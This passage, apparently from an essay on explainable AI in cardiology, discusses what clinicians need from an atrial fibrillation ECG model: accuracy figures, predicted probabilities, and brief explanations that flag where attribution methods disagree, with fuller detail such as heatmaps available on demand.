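Clinicians first need to know how accurate the model is, because that matters even when they ignore the explanation. The accuracy figures should come from patients like the ones they treat and include the share of positive results that are correct. The physicians in the study by Storås and colleagues also asked for the predicted probability, which the heatmaps did not show.

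The hardest requirement to meet in a short explanation is showing where methods disagree, because a map from every method would overwhelm a busy doctor and a single map would hide the conflict. Rahman and colleagues recommend a short explanation with further detail on demand. The same format would suit a warning that two methods differ.

An alert for AF could do this in a few lines. The screen would show the patient's ECG in the usual 12-lead format, the predicted probability and the share of such alerts that had been correct at that hospital. One line would give a finding and the result of testing it, such as that restoring the P waves lowers the probability from 93% to 60%. If IG had highlighted the R peaks instead, the doctor would also read that the two results differ and that IG compares this ECG with a flat line. On a general ward, most doctors could stop there. A specialist could open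 the heatmap or check whether making the rhythm regular lowers the probability further.
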